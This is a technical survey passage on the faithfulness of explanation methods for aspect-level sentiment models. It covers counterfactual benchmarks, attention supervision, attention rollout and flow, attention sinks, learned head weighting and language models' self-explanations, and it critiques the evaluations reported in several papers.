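CEBaB isolates the causal effect of an aspect only if the edit changes nothing else that affects the rating, and people rarely change just one thing. For example, two edits were made to the same review. The first was meant to make the ambiance negative and reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The second was meant to remove any opinion of the ambiance, but it says "loved" instead of "hated". Most labelers agreed that the second text gave no opinion of the ambiance, so both edits met their goals, but the first text was rated one star and the second five. The benchmark would attribute that difference to the ambiance. Many edits also replaced much of the text, and the distribution of the share of characters replaced has one peak at about 77%.

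Abraham and colleagues measured some of this noise with 176 pairs of edits. The two edits in each pair had the same original review and the same goal, and in most pairs their majority ratings differed by at most one star. That is reassuring for averages, but one star is as large as the average effect of changing the service from negative to positive, so a single edited review is weak evidence about a single explanation.

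Toker and colleagues avoid human edits by generating the texts with GPT-4o. They define how concepts such as education and work experience influence one another, and GPT-4o writes a text from the resulting concept values. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, update the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with everything else fixed.

On their three datasets, which cover illness, job applications and workplace violence, the ranking of the methods reversed. Counterfactuals written by a language model had an average error of 0.55, against 0.34 for the best matching method. They suggest that language models do better on CEBaB because they are good at imitating how people edit short reviews. If so, the low errors on CEBaB partly measure resemblance to human editing. But the new texts are also about 300 words long and have more concepts that affect one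 another, so the reversal may be more informative about those tasks than about restaurant reviews.

### Rewording a review without changing its meaning

An edit can also leave every opinion unchanged. If "Great food" becomes "Excellent food" and the prediction stays the same, most people would expect the explanation to stay the same too, with "excellent" in place of "great".

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP on film reviews labelled for the sentiment of the whole text. They reworded the reviews by giving each word a 20% chance of being replaced with a synonym. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of different texts with the same label. For BERT, the score fell by 10% to 14% after rewording, for instance from 0.110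 to 0.095 on the test set of film-review sentences.

The drop is statistically significant there (p = 0.021), but the score compares different positive reviews with each other instead of comparing each review with its own rewording. Two reviews can be labelled positive for entirely different reasons, so a faithful method could score low even before any rewording.

The SHAP scores may also have been poor to begin with. Sakib and colleagues allowed only 100 model runs per text, and by their formula, masking the five highest-ranked tokens lowered BERT's confidence by just 0.02 on average. DistilBERT's stability score was close to zero throughout and fell by 13% to 23%, a larger proportion than BERT's, although they describe its explanations as more robust.

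A stable explanation is a sign of faithfulness only if the model is stable too. A model might have learned a strong score for "great" and a weak one for "excellent", and still label the food positive when "excellent" replaces "great" because the review also contains "friendly". A faithful explanation would then have to change, and a method that gave "excellent" the old score of "great" would be stable but wrong. A tester could compare each review with its rewording and measure how much the explanation and the model's probability for every aspect change. A large change in the explanation would count against it only if the model still responded the same way to further edits of the same words.

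## Training attention to point at the right words

Standard training doesn't penalize a sentiment model for attending to the wrong words, so some researchers have tried to teach the model which words to attend to or to change the network around the attention weights. These methods often produce better-looking heatmaps and sometimes more accurate models. But neither improvement means the weights have become faithful, so we need to check which tests each method improved on.

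### A loss that pulls attention towards marked words

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) studies a task close to aspect-level sentiment, in which a model predicts the sentiment that a given source expresses towards a given target. In "I respect my collaborator", the source is "I", the target is "my collaborator", and the marked opinion word is "respect".

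They used two corpora in which annotators had marked such words. MPQA is mostly news text, with sentiments labeled positive, negative or neutral. GFBF (good-for/bad-for) records whether one person or event helps or harms another, as in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare". The marked phrases average more than four words in MPQA and fewer than two in GFBF.

The model is a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer, and its classifier receives only the weighted sum of the hidden states. The attention formula includes each word's distance from the source and the target. These distances differ from word to word, so they don't cancel out, unlike the aspect vector in ATAE-LSTM's printed equations.

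To train the attention, Zhong and colleagues define a target weight A_i for each word. If the annotators marked k words, each of these has a target of 1/k and every other word has a target of zero. If the source has no marked sentiment towards the target, all words have the same target. The training loss is then

L = L_label + λ Σ_i A_i ln(A_i / α_i)

where L_label is the usual penalty for a wrong label, α_i is the model's attention weight, and λ is 0.3. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the weights match their targets. With a single marked word, it equals −ln α_i for that word. In the running example about the food, "great" had a weight of 0.32, which gives a penalty of 1.14. At a weight of 0.90, the penalty would be 0.11.

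In the deep memory network without location information, the attention formula ranks the words in the same order for the food and the service, so training with this loss couldn't put "great" first for the food and "dreadful" first for the service.

Training the LSTM's attention improved its predictions on both corpora. In the table, the tasks that include detection also require the model to recognize pairs with no marked sentiment. The scores for those tasks are F-scores, and the others are accuracies.

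| Task | Ordinary attention | Marked words predicted as a second task | Attention trained on marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA, with detection | 32.7 | 34.9 | 37.6 |
| MPQA, polarity only | 62.4 | 63.0 | 68.7 |
| GFBF, with detection | 60.4 | 61.4 | 65.4 |
| GFBF, polarity only | 80.4 | 85.1 | 88.7 |

Training attention gained 4.9 to 8.3 points, and 2.8 to 9.2 points on data held out from development. With only 100 marked examples, the gain was still about 2.5 points. The annotations also helped more as targets for attention than as a second prediction task. Kaljahi and Foster had found almost no benefit from a second prediction task on the SemEval reviews, but they didn't train attention on their marked words.

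### Probes-needed and mass-needed

Zhong and colleagues test faithfulness by measuring how quickly a reader who follows the attention weights would reach the word that most influences the prediction. They find that word by replacing each word in turn with a token for unknown words and recording the drop in the model's confidence. This is a leave-one-out score, although they describe it as based on LIME.

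Probes-needed is the position of the most influential word when we sort the words by attention, so the best value is 1. Mass-needed is the total attention on the words ranked above it, so the best value is 0. (The printed formula for mass-needed adds 1, but the reported values are all below 1, so they must leave it out.)

Unlike Kendall's tau, probes-needed and mass-needed are unaffected by the order of unimportant words. In "service was slow and dreadful", attention gave "dreadful" 0.60 and "slow" 0.25. If "dreadful" is the most influential word, probes-needed is 1 and mass-needed is 0. If "slow" is the most influential, probes-needed is 2 and mass-needed is 0.60. Tau had been higher for the method that ranked "slow" first.

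The same measures can test plausibility if we look for a marked word instead of the most influential one. The table gives the averages for GFBF.

| Attention on GFBF | Probes to a marked word | Probes to the most influential word, label correct | Probes to the most influential word, label wrong | Mass to the most influential word, label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.00 | 8.46 | 8.71 | 0.78 |
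| Trained on 100 examples | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.24 | 0.12 |
| Trained on all examples | 1.55 | 2.02 | 2.68 | 0.10 |

After training, the most influential word was usually at or near the top of the attention ranking. The improvement on wrong predictions is especially good evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that only looked sensible could easily miss the word that caused a mistake. But training also changed the model, which may have started to rely on the marked words, so the trained weights explain only the new model.

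Zhong and colleagues also conclude that ordinary attention on GFBF is systematically wrong, because its mass-needed is well above the 0.5 they expect by chance. That chance level is correct only if the weights are nearly equal. If one word in a 20-word sentence has almost all the attention and the most influential word is chosen at random, mass-needed averages about 0.95.

The chance level for probes-needed is (n + 1)/2 in a sentence of n words, so 8.46 is worse than chance only in sentences of 15 words or fewer. The six GFBF sentences in the paper's appendix all have at least 17 words. Ordinary attention was a poor guide to the most influential word, but these figures don't show that it was worse than a random ranking.

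### Plausible but unfaithful attention on MPQA

On MPQA, training the attention weights made them more convincing to readers, but they were still a poor guide to what the model used. Zhong and colleagues collected about 700 judgments from paid workers on examples that both models had labeled correctly. The workers found the trained attention sensible in 93.3% of judgments and the ordinary attention in 87.9%. They preferred the trained version in 34.7% and the ordinary one in 18.0%, and the rest were draws.

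Yet finding the most influential word with the trained weights took an average of 16.98 probes, which covered 0.688 of the attention. Zhong and colleagues call this worse than random, which is true of the number of probes if the sentences average fewer than 33 words. They don't report the average length, and their sample sentences range from 9 to 35 words. Even a result close to chance would mean the heatmap was useless for finding the most influential word, however sensible it looked.

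They suspect that the long marked phrases are to blame. In one example, annotators marked "dissatisfaction over", although the model may not need "over". Training then pulls attention towards words that the model doesn't use.

This can't be the whole explanation. If the trained attention ranked all the words of a five-word phrase first, it would take at most five probes to find any of them. An average of 17 probes means the most influential word was often outside the marked phrase, or training often failed to move the phrase to the top. The workers' ratings are only weak evidence against the second possibility, because the workers also found most of the ordinary heatmaps sensible.

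If the influential word is outside the phrase, the LSTM may have copied information from it into the hidden state at "dissatisfaction", so the attention could be on the right position but the wrong word. Alternatively, several words in a long phrase may support the same label, so removing any one of them hardly changes the model's confidence. The "most influential" word would then be nearly arbitrary, and its average rank would be close to chance. Reporting how much confidence dropped when that word was removed would help test this. Zhong and colleagues also give no figures for ordinary attention on MPQA, so we can't tell whether training the attention made it more or less faithful.

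### Later results with marked words

More recent experiments have also made attention more plausible without clearly making it more faithful. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained one of BERT's 144 attention heads to attend to words that people had marked in hateful posts. A score for overlap with the marked words rose from 0.130 to 0.539, and accuracy barely changed.

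In the deletion tests, sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013 (lower is better), but comprehensiveness worsened from 0.447 to 0.417. These differences are hard to interpret because the two models were trained separately and may have different highest possible scores. The classifier can also use the other 143 heads, so the trained head could match the marked words without being the main basis for the prediction.

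*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) similarly reports that training on marked words makes attention more plausible without reducing accuracy.

The large accuracy gains on MPQA and GFBF may not carry over to other tasks. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained the attention of four small transformers on marked words from six datasets, including film reviews. The marked words sometimes helped models classify texts from a new domain, but results varied with task and model. Marked words that were enough on their own for a confident prediction were not reliably the ones that helped in training.

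### Letting the model choose the words

Marking words is expensive, so Tang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Progressive Self-Supervised Attention Learning for Aspect-Level Sentiment Analysis*, use the model's own attention to choose them. They worked directly on aspect-level models, including a later version of the memory network in which the aspect can change how attention ranks the words. They wanted to stop attention from concentrating on a few frequent opinion words and neglecting rarer ones. Their method has five steps:

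1. Train the model in the usual way.
2. Run it on each training sentence and find the word with the most attention. Skip the sentence if the weights are too evenly spread.
3. Record that word as helpful if the predicted label is correct, and as misleading if it is wrong.
4. Mask the recorded words, train the model further on the masked sentences, and return to step 2, for up to five rounds.
5. Train a final model on the original sentences, with an extra penalty that pulls the helpful words towards equal attention weights and the misleading words towards zero.

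One training sentence is "The place is small and crowded but the service is quick", which is negative about the place. "Small" is selected in the first round and "crowded" in the second, and the model predicts the correct label both times. In the third round, with both words masked, the model attends most to "quick" and wrongly predicts positive. In the fourth round, the weights are too even to select a word. The final attention targets are 0.5 each for "small" and "crowded" and 0 for "quick".

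The method raised the memory network's accuracy from 69.0% to 70.5% on laptops and from 77.3% to 78.8% on restaurants. Tang, Lu and colleagues also give an example from another model, where the weight on "uncomfortable" in a sentence about a folding chair rose from 0.006 to 0.294 and the label changed from neutral to negative. But they measured only accuracy and F1, so they didn't test whether the new weights were more faithful.

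The method assumes that the word with the most attention has the greatest effect on the prediction, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to establish. Tang, Lu and colleagues call this a fact, but in the deletion tests on other tasks, removing that word seldom changed the label and sometimes made the model more confident.

The assumption can also give a word the wrong target. In the worked example about the food, "great" has the most attention and contributes 0.64, while "dreadful" contributes −0.57. If the other words counted slightly more against the food, the model would wrongly predict negative. The method would then record "great" as misleading, although it was the main evidence for the correct label.

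### Choosing the words by gradient

The same group addressed part of this problem in *Enhanced Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Models with Progressive Self-supervised Attention Learning* (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2021). They cite Jain and Wallace's finding that attention often doesn't correlate with gradients, and offer a second way to choose the word in step 2. They multiply each hidden state by the gradient of the output with respect to it, take the absolute value, and average the result over several copies with random noise added.

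The table shows the accuracy of a BERT model with an added attention layer. The random control masks randomly chosen words between rounds.

| Training | Laptops | Restaurants | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.5% | 86.8% | 76.3% |
| Random words masked | 81.8% | 87.1% | 76.9% |
| Words chosen by attention | 82.2% | 87.5% | 77.2% |
| Words chosen by gradient | 82.6% | 87.9% | 77.6% |

Choosing by gradient gave higher accuracy than choosing by attention for all three models and all three datasets that Su and colleagues tested. The differences are small (0.4 points on laptops is about three of 639 test cases), but their consistency suggests that the most attended word is not always the best one to train on.

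Accuracy also rose in the random control, possibly because masking reduces overfitting, so an accuracy gain is poor evidence that the chosen words had influenced the predictions.

The gradient version no longer assumes that attention identifies the influential word. However, it scores hidden states, which also contain information about other words, and its absolute value doesn't show whether a word supports the label. It would still record "great" as misleading in the example above. Su and colleagues again measured only accuracy and F1, so it is unclear whether training on the words selected by gradient made the final attention weights faithful.

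### Keeping hidden states close to their words

Other methods leave the attention targets alone and try to make each hidden state represent its own word. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suspected that LSTMs discard information about individual words because classification gives them no reason to keep it. One of their remedies, called tying, adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden state h_t and its word embedding e_t:

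(δ / T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖²

Here T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another remedy is to mask 15% of the words and train the LSTM to predict them from the hidden states, as in BERT.

Both remedies made the models more sensitive to altered attention weights. The table gives F1 before the weights were altered and the number of points it dropped afterward.

| Data and training | F1 | Weights shuffled | Weights made equal |
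|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, ordinary | 84.2 | −5.0 | −2.8 |
| Film-review sentences, tying | 83.5 | −18.0 | −7.0 |
| Film-review sentences, guessing masked words | 82.8 | −15.6 | −5.9 |
| Full film reviews, ordinary | 88.3 | −13.4 | −10.0 |
| Full film reviews, tying | 87.1 | −43.3 | −56.2 |
| Full film reviews, guessing masked words | 87.5 | −26.5 | −22.8 |

Tutek and Šnajder also ran the classifier on each hidden state separately. In one film-review sentence, almost every hidden state in the ordinary model gave nearly the same prediction as the whole sentence. With tying, the predictions for neutral words moved closer to undecided. This supports the explanation that changing the attention weights often has little effect on the prediction because the hidden states are nearly interchangeable.

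The altered-attention test shows that the weights matter more after tying, but it doesn't show that they rank the words correctly. Tutek and Šnajder didn't run a deletion test. Jukić and colleagues later found that the same penalty increased agreement between saliency methods, but that doesn't establish faithfulness either.

None of these models was aspect-level. Tying hidden states to word embeddings could cause a problem in ATAE-LSTM, because its printed equations let the aspect affect the prediction only through the hidden states. If every hidden state were identical to its word embedding, the model would give the food and the service the same label. An aspect-level version would need to keep information about the aspect in the hidden states, or use an attention formula in which the aspect can change how the words are ranked.

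### Adding a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras instead multiply each term of the weighted sum by a number that depends on the word but not on its context:

c = Σ_i α_i s_i h_i

The network learns s_i during training. In the simplest version, it learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by that number, and adds up the entries of the result to get s_i, so "dreadful" has the same s_i in every review.

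The method improved deletion results, but mostly for attention multiplied by its gradient. For that product, the simplest version of the method lowered the share of words that had to be removed before the label flipped from 0.32 to 0.17 with one attention formula and from 0.41 to 0.21 with the other. For plain attention weights, the share fell only from 0.44 to 0.39 and from 0.60 to 0.52. But removing the word with the most attention flipped fewer labels than before (7.3% instead of 8.4%, and 4.3% instead of 5.4%).

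One possible reason is that a heatmap of α_i now leaves out one more factor than before. With a linear classifier, position i contributes α_i s_i (w_c · h_i), and attention times gradient still gives this contribution in full. A developer who adopts this training method should show attention times gradient, since the plain weights may be a worse guide to the most important word than they were in the original model.

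These experiments used whole-text tasks. In an aspect-level model, s_i would be the same for the food and the service, so the network could distinguish the two aspects only through the attention weights or hidden states.

### Replacing attention scores with attribution scores

Chen and colleagues use integrated gradients instead of attention scores in the part of their aspect-level network that connects related words. They first train BERT with two extra self-attention layers to predict the polarity, and calculate how much each token contributes to this prediction at each layer. They then use these scores to weight the links in a graph of the sentence's grammar. A second network processes the graph, and the final classifier combines the second network's output with that of the self-attention layers.

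Using the attribution scores raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3% on laptops, from 86.3% to 87.6% on restaurants, and from 83.8% to 85.6% on MAMS, a dataset whose sentences mention several aspects. The gain on MAMS is encouraging because a model needs to match opinions to aspects there, but Chen and colleagues tested the scores as explanations only with example heatmaps.

The scores may also fail to explain the final label, because they describe how the tokens affected the first network's output. The label comes from the final classifier, which could ignore the scores or combine them with other information. The scores are also absolute values, so they don't show whether a word supports the label. Using integrated gradients inside a model therefore raises the same question of faithfulness as using attention. One way to test this would be to alter the scores, keep the text fixed and see whether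 the final label changes.

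## Attention in transformers and large language models

ATAE-LSTM computes one attention weight per word, so the weights can be drawn directly as a heatmap. BERT has 144 attention heads, and in each head every position has its own weights over all the positions. "Great food but the service was dreadful!" has eight tokens, or ten with the markers at the start and end. BERT therefore computes 144 × 10 × 10, or 14,400, weights for it, even when the input includes no question about the aspect. Getting one number per word requires choosing among these weights or combining them.

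*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows three heads of the language model Phi-3.5-mini as it answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football report. One head gives large weights to the three distances in the report, and the other two attend to seemingly unrelated words. Showing readers only the first head because it looks sensible would select for plausibility, since the picture does not establish that this head influenced the answer.

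### Rollout and flow

Another option is to average the heads in the last layer and show how much attention the classification token pays to each word. (This token is the marker at the start, and its final vector goes to the classifier.) But by the last layer, the vector at "food" also contains information from other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They average the heads in each layer and then allow for the residual connection, which carries each position's previous vector forward:

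A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

W contains the averaged attention weights, and I gives each position a weight of 1 on itself. Rollout multiplies the A matrices across the layers, so for two layers it is A₂A₁. The table gives invented weights for a model with two layers and three positions.

| Layer and attending position | Weight on classification token | Weight on "food" | Weight on "great" |
|---|---|---|---|
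| Layer 1, classification token | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Layer 1, "food" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, "great" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, classification token | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

With the residual connection included, the last row becomes 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Information from "great" can then reach the classification token by three paths:

- through the classification token's own vector: 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.090
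- through the vector at "food": 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.140
- through the vector at "great": 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045

These add up to 0.275 for "great", and the same calculation gives 0.225 for "food". The last layer gave "food" seven times as much attention as "great", but rollout ranks "great" first because the vector at "food" already contained much of the vector for "great".

Attention flow, the second method that Abnar and Zuidema proposed, treats the weights in A as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow between the classification token and each word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the three paths to "great" carry 0.15, 0.35 and 0.05, for a total of 0.55, and the paths to "food" carry a total of 0.45. The classification token's own total is 0.70, so the three totals add up to 1.70. They need not sum to one because the method calculates the flow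 to each position separately.

Both methods assume that attention weights measure how much information moves between positions. They ignore the length and direction of the vectors, as well as the feed-forward network. They also assume that the residual connection carries half of each vector, which is probably too little for BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that 18.8% of a position's new vector comes from other positions, compared with almost half under rollout. If the residual connection carried 80% in the example, rollout would give "food" 0.132 and "great" 0.092, reversing their order.

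Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a token for unknown words and compared the effects with the attention scores. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, which means that much of the improvement comes from avoiding the last layer's weights.

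Rollout and flow hardly helped on sentiment. For DistilBERT trained on film-review sentences, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. This fits the low agreement between saliency methods that Neely and colleagues later found for DistilBERT.

### Weighting attention by gradients

Rollout produces the same scores whichever polarity we want to explain, and it can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, address this by replacing the attention weights in each layer:

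Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

∇A is the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight. R is a relevance score, which the method computes by dividing the class score among the inputs of each layer in turn. The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and the plus sign means setting negative results to zero. The method then multiplies the matrices for all the layers, as in rollout. A head that attends strongly to "food" but barely affects the label therefore has little influence on the result.

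Setting negative values to zero hides the evidence against a label, which readers may also need. In a review that praises the food and calls the service "dreadful", that word could lower the positive score for the food without appearing in the explanation. A developer would then miss that the model had mixed up the aspects. Running the method again for the negative label might reveal the word.

Chefer and colleagues found that their scores for BERT matched the words people had marked in film reviews better than raw attention or rollout did, which is evidence of plausibility. They ran deletion tests only on images, masking the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring the network's average accuracy. Accuracy was 17.0% with their method, 20.1% with rollout and 24.0% with raw attention (lower is better). The violation test also favored methods that combine attention with gradients, but it too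 used transformers that answered questions about images.

Relevance scores have since worked well on large language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compares AttnLRP, which passes relevance back through attention layers, with plain gradients on 60 failures in tasks such as coding and mathematics. All 60 failures could be fixed using AttnLRP, with an average of 1.7 token changes each, compared with 58 using gradients, with an average of 3.7.

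### Attention sinks

Transformers often give most of their attention to tokens that contain almost no information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of these tokens, called attention sinks. In Llama and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. In BERT, the sinks are the markers and punctuation. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens have large weights but add little because their vectors are short. A common explanation for sinks is that softmax forces the weights to sum to one even when no token is relevant, so the excess weight goes to these tokens.

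The first token is a convenient target for attention in models that generate text from left to right. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can therefore attend to the first one, but attention never brings information from other tokens into the first token's vector.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats an attention sink's vector as approximately zero. If the sink's weight is a, the head's output is then (1 − a) times the weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, so a larger sink weight scales the output down.

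Attention sinks make the raw weights misleading as explanations. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.06 to "great", 0.01 to "dreadful" and 0.03 to everything else. A heatmap would show one dark square, on a token that doesn't help explain the prediction. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the rest gives "great" 0.60, which looks more informative. But a second head with weights of 0.990, 0.006, 0.001 and 0.003 would look identical after rescaling, although "great" contributes only a tenth as much to that head's output.

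Sinks can affect a model's predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2. As they shrank this vector towards zero, the model's predictions became steadily worse. They think the sink cancels small amounts of noise that accumulate from many weakly attended tokens. Attention weights accounted for only 8% of the variance in the first token's contribution. They also left sinks out of their main deletion tests because removing them would have distorted the comparison between measures.

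Rollout makes the problem worse in such models. If every position gave 90% of its attention to the first token, rollout would attribute about 95% of the last position's vector to that token after five layers. Abnar and Zuidema expected a bias towards early tokens and suggested correcting for how many positions each token can attend to. That correction wouldn't remove a sink, which attracts far more attention than its position alone explains.

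Building a dedicated sink into the model may not solve this. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a language model with a learned slot for excess attention. The slot absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the slot out of the final design.

### Learning which heads to use

Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't assume that every head is equally informative. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ for each head and scores a word s by

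score(s) = Σ_l Σ_h θ_lh a_lh(s)

where a_lh(s) is the attention that the generated text pays to the word in head h of layer l. To learn the coefficients, they take 2,000 example texts and make 32 altered versions of each, removing every token with a probability of one half. They then adjust the coefficients so that the scores of the remaining tokens predict how probable the model's original answer still is. This costs about 64,000 runs of the model, but explaining a new text afterwards requires no further deletions.

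AT2 was tested on three models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 400 examples from each of six datasets that covered summaries, question answering and opinions on global issues. One measure was the drop in the answer's log-probability after removing the five highest-ranked tokens or sentences. The other was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. AT2 consistently beat both gradients and a plain average of attention across all heads. It performed about as well as fitting a separate model for each text to the effects of many deletions, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average did badly.

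The coefficients also worked on datasets other than the one used to learn them, which makes it less likely that AT2 had only memorized features of one task. Computing the scores took less than half as long as one run of the language model, even when the program had to recalculate the attention weights. (Many fast implementations never store them.)

The AT2 result is the best evidence so far that attention weights can help explain a large language model. It shows that the weights contain information about the effects of deleting text, but that extracting this information requires measuring some of those effects first. It doesn't justify showing the raw weights, which had mixed results compared with random scores when Huang and Chan controlled how much text each method kept.

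*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images. It uses the average attention in each of 1,152 heads to predict the effect of hiding part of an image.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 ignores interactions between words, which would be a problem for phrases such as "not good". They also point out that a model about to choose between "cat" and "dog" may attend to evidence for both. In sentiment analysis, AT2 could therefore fail to distinguish words that support a label from words that oppose it. If "great" and "dreadful" received the same attention in every head, they would get the same score. None of the tests used aspect-level sentiment. For that task, it would be worth learning the coefficients on reviews with opposing opinions.

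### Attribution graphs

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. For example, a model given a review that calls the food "great" might first write "The reviewer praises the food" and then answer "positive". The answer may depend mostly on the sentence the model wrote, so a method that links the answer directly to the review could miss the importance of "great".

In December 2025, Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced a method called CAGE to follow these indirect routes. It works in four steps:

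1. Use any saliency method to score how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on every earlier generated sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one.
3. Treat the scores as links in a graph that runs from earlier text to later text.
4. Multiply the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer, and add up the paths.

Suppose the answer has a dependence score of 0.8 on the intermediate sentence and 0.1 on each of two sentences in the review. If the intermediate sentence has a score of 0.9 on the first review sentence and 0.1 on the second, the first gets a total of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.82, and the second gets 0.18. The direct scores alone would make the two review sentences look equally important.

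Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five saliency methods on four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their main result, an average gain of 40%, comes from mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences added. The score measures how evenly an explanation covers the sentences needed to solve the problem. This is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, since a model might not have used all of those sentences.

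Deletion tests removed sentences from the prompt in order of importance and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE improved every score, by 16% on average for the mathematics problems and 11% for two other datasets.

The choice of saliency method mattered more than the graph. On the mathematics problems with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, attention multiplied by integrated gradients scored 0.429 without the graph and 0.409 with it (lower is better). Scoring each sentence by removing it gave 0.285 without the graph and 0.221 with it. A deletion test favors methods that use deletion, but the gap is large enough that I would choose the saliency method before deciding whether to use the graph. Walker and Ewetz didn't compare CAGE with AT2 or use aspect-level data. Setting negative scores to zero would hide evidence against a label, as it does in the method by Chefer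 and colleagues.

### Explanations for current aspect-level models

Developers now build aspect-level systems in two main ways. They either train a transformer such as BERT further on labeled reviews or describe the task to a large language model in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples. The choice affects which explanations are practical. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) warned in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that gradient methods and SHAP need a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. LIME with 1,000 altered texts has to run the model 1,000 times to explain one label for one aspect. Users who reach a model only through a company's website or programming interface usually can't see its attention weights or gradients.

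LIME and SHAP are still common choices for explaining fine-tuned models. *Statistical Measures for Explainable Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Stracqualursi and Agati, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Perikos and Diamantopoulos that applied both, along with gradient methods, to fine-tuned aspect-level models. The methods identified influential words but required a lot of computation and were sensitive to the model's architecture.

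Stracqualursi and Agati use statistics of the model's output instead. They ran PyABSA, a free software library that finds aspects and predicts their polarity, on 978 posts and 11,547 comments from three Reddit communities about the environment. For each aspect, they averaged the predicted probability of each of the three polarities over all its mentions, then calculated dominance and entropy. Dominance is the largest of the three averages. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, from 0 when one polarity has all of it to about 1.10 when all three are equal.

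Their example is the aspect "battery" in three sentences:

| Sentence | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Dominance is 0.40 and entropy is 1.07, almost the maximum. Stracqualursi and Agati interpret this as high uncertainty in the model, but its predictions for the first two sentences were confident, and those sentences express opposite opinions. High entropy can therefore mean that the model's predictions are uncertain or that people disagree. Stracqualursi and Agati's separate confidence measure, the average of the highest probability in each sentence, helps to distinguish the two and is 0.79 here.

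These statistics are easy to compute and need no labeled data, so they are useful for noticing when a model starts to behave differently. But they don't explain why the model makes its predictions. A model that labeled every mention of oil negative because of the word "oil" would have low entropy and high dominance, and these statistics would not reveal the fault.

### Reasons that models write themselves

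A prompted language model can also write a reason for its label. For example, it might answer that the sentiment toward the food is positive because the reviewer calls it "great". This explanation is easy to read, but the model could generate the same sentence because "great" fits the label, even if the word had no effect on the label. Testers can check these explanations without access to the model's internals.

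*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) uses three checks of faithfulness. In the first, the model names the most important word, and the tester replaces it with a redaction marker. In the second, the model does the redacting itself. In the third, the model edits the text to reverse its own label. In each check, a fresh session of the model labels the altered text, and the explanation passes if the label changes.

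They tested two versions of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2, on tweets, news topics and inference between sentences. They then trained the models on better explanations. To create these, they removed each word in turn and found the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the predicted label. For the tweets, the table gives the share of explanations that passed when the model could name or change only one word.

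| Check | 7 billion parameters, before | After training | 13 billion parameters, before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Redact the word | 10.2% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Edit the text to reverse the label | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The scores before training were low partly because, in most tweets, no single word was enough to decide the label. Even the words that Doi and colleagues found by deletion changed the label in only 34.2% of cases for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger one. The untrained models still scored less than half of these maximums.

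Training on these explanations clearly helped, while training on the correct labels did not. The models may have become better at reporting what affects their own predictions, or may have learned which words affect sentiment models in general. Testing each model with the words the other named would help distinguish these possibilities.

Passing the editing check shows that a model can predict how it would respond to a new text, but it doesn't establish why the model chose its first label. The model could reverse that label by changing "great" to "terrible" even if it had originally relied on another word.

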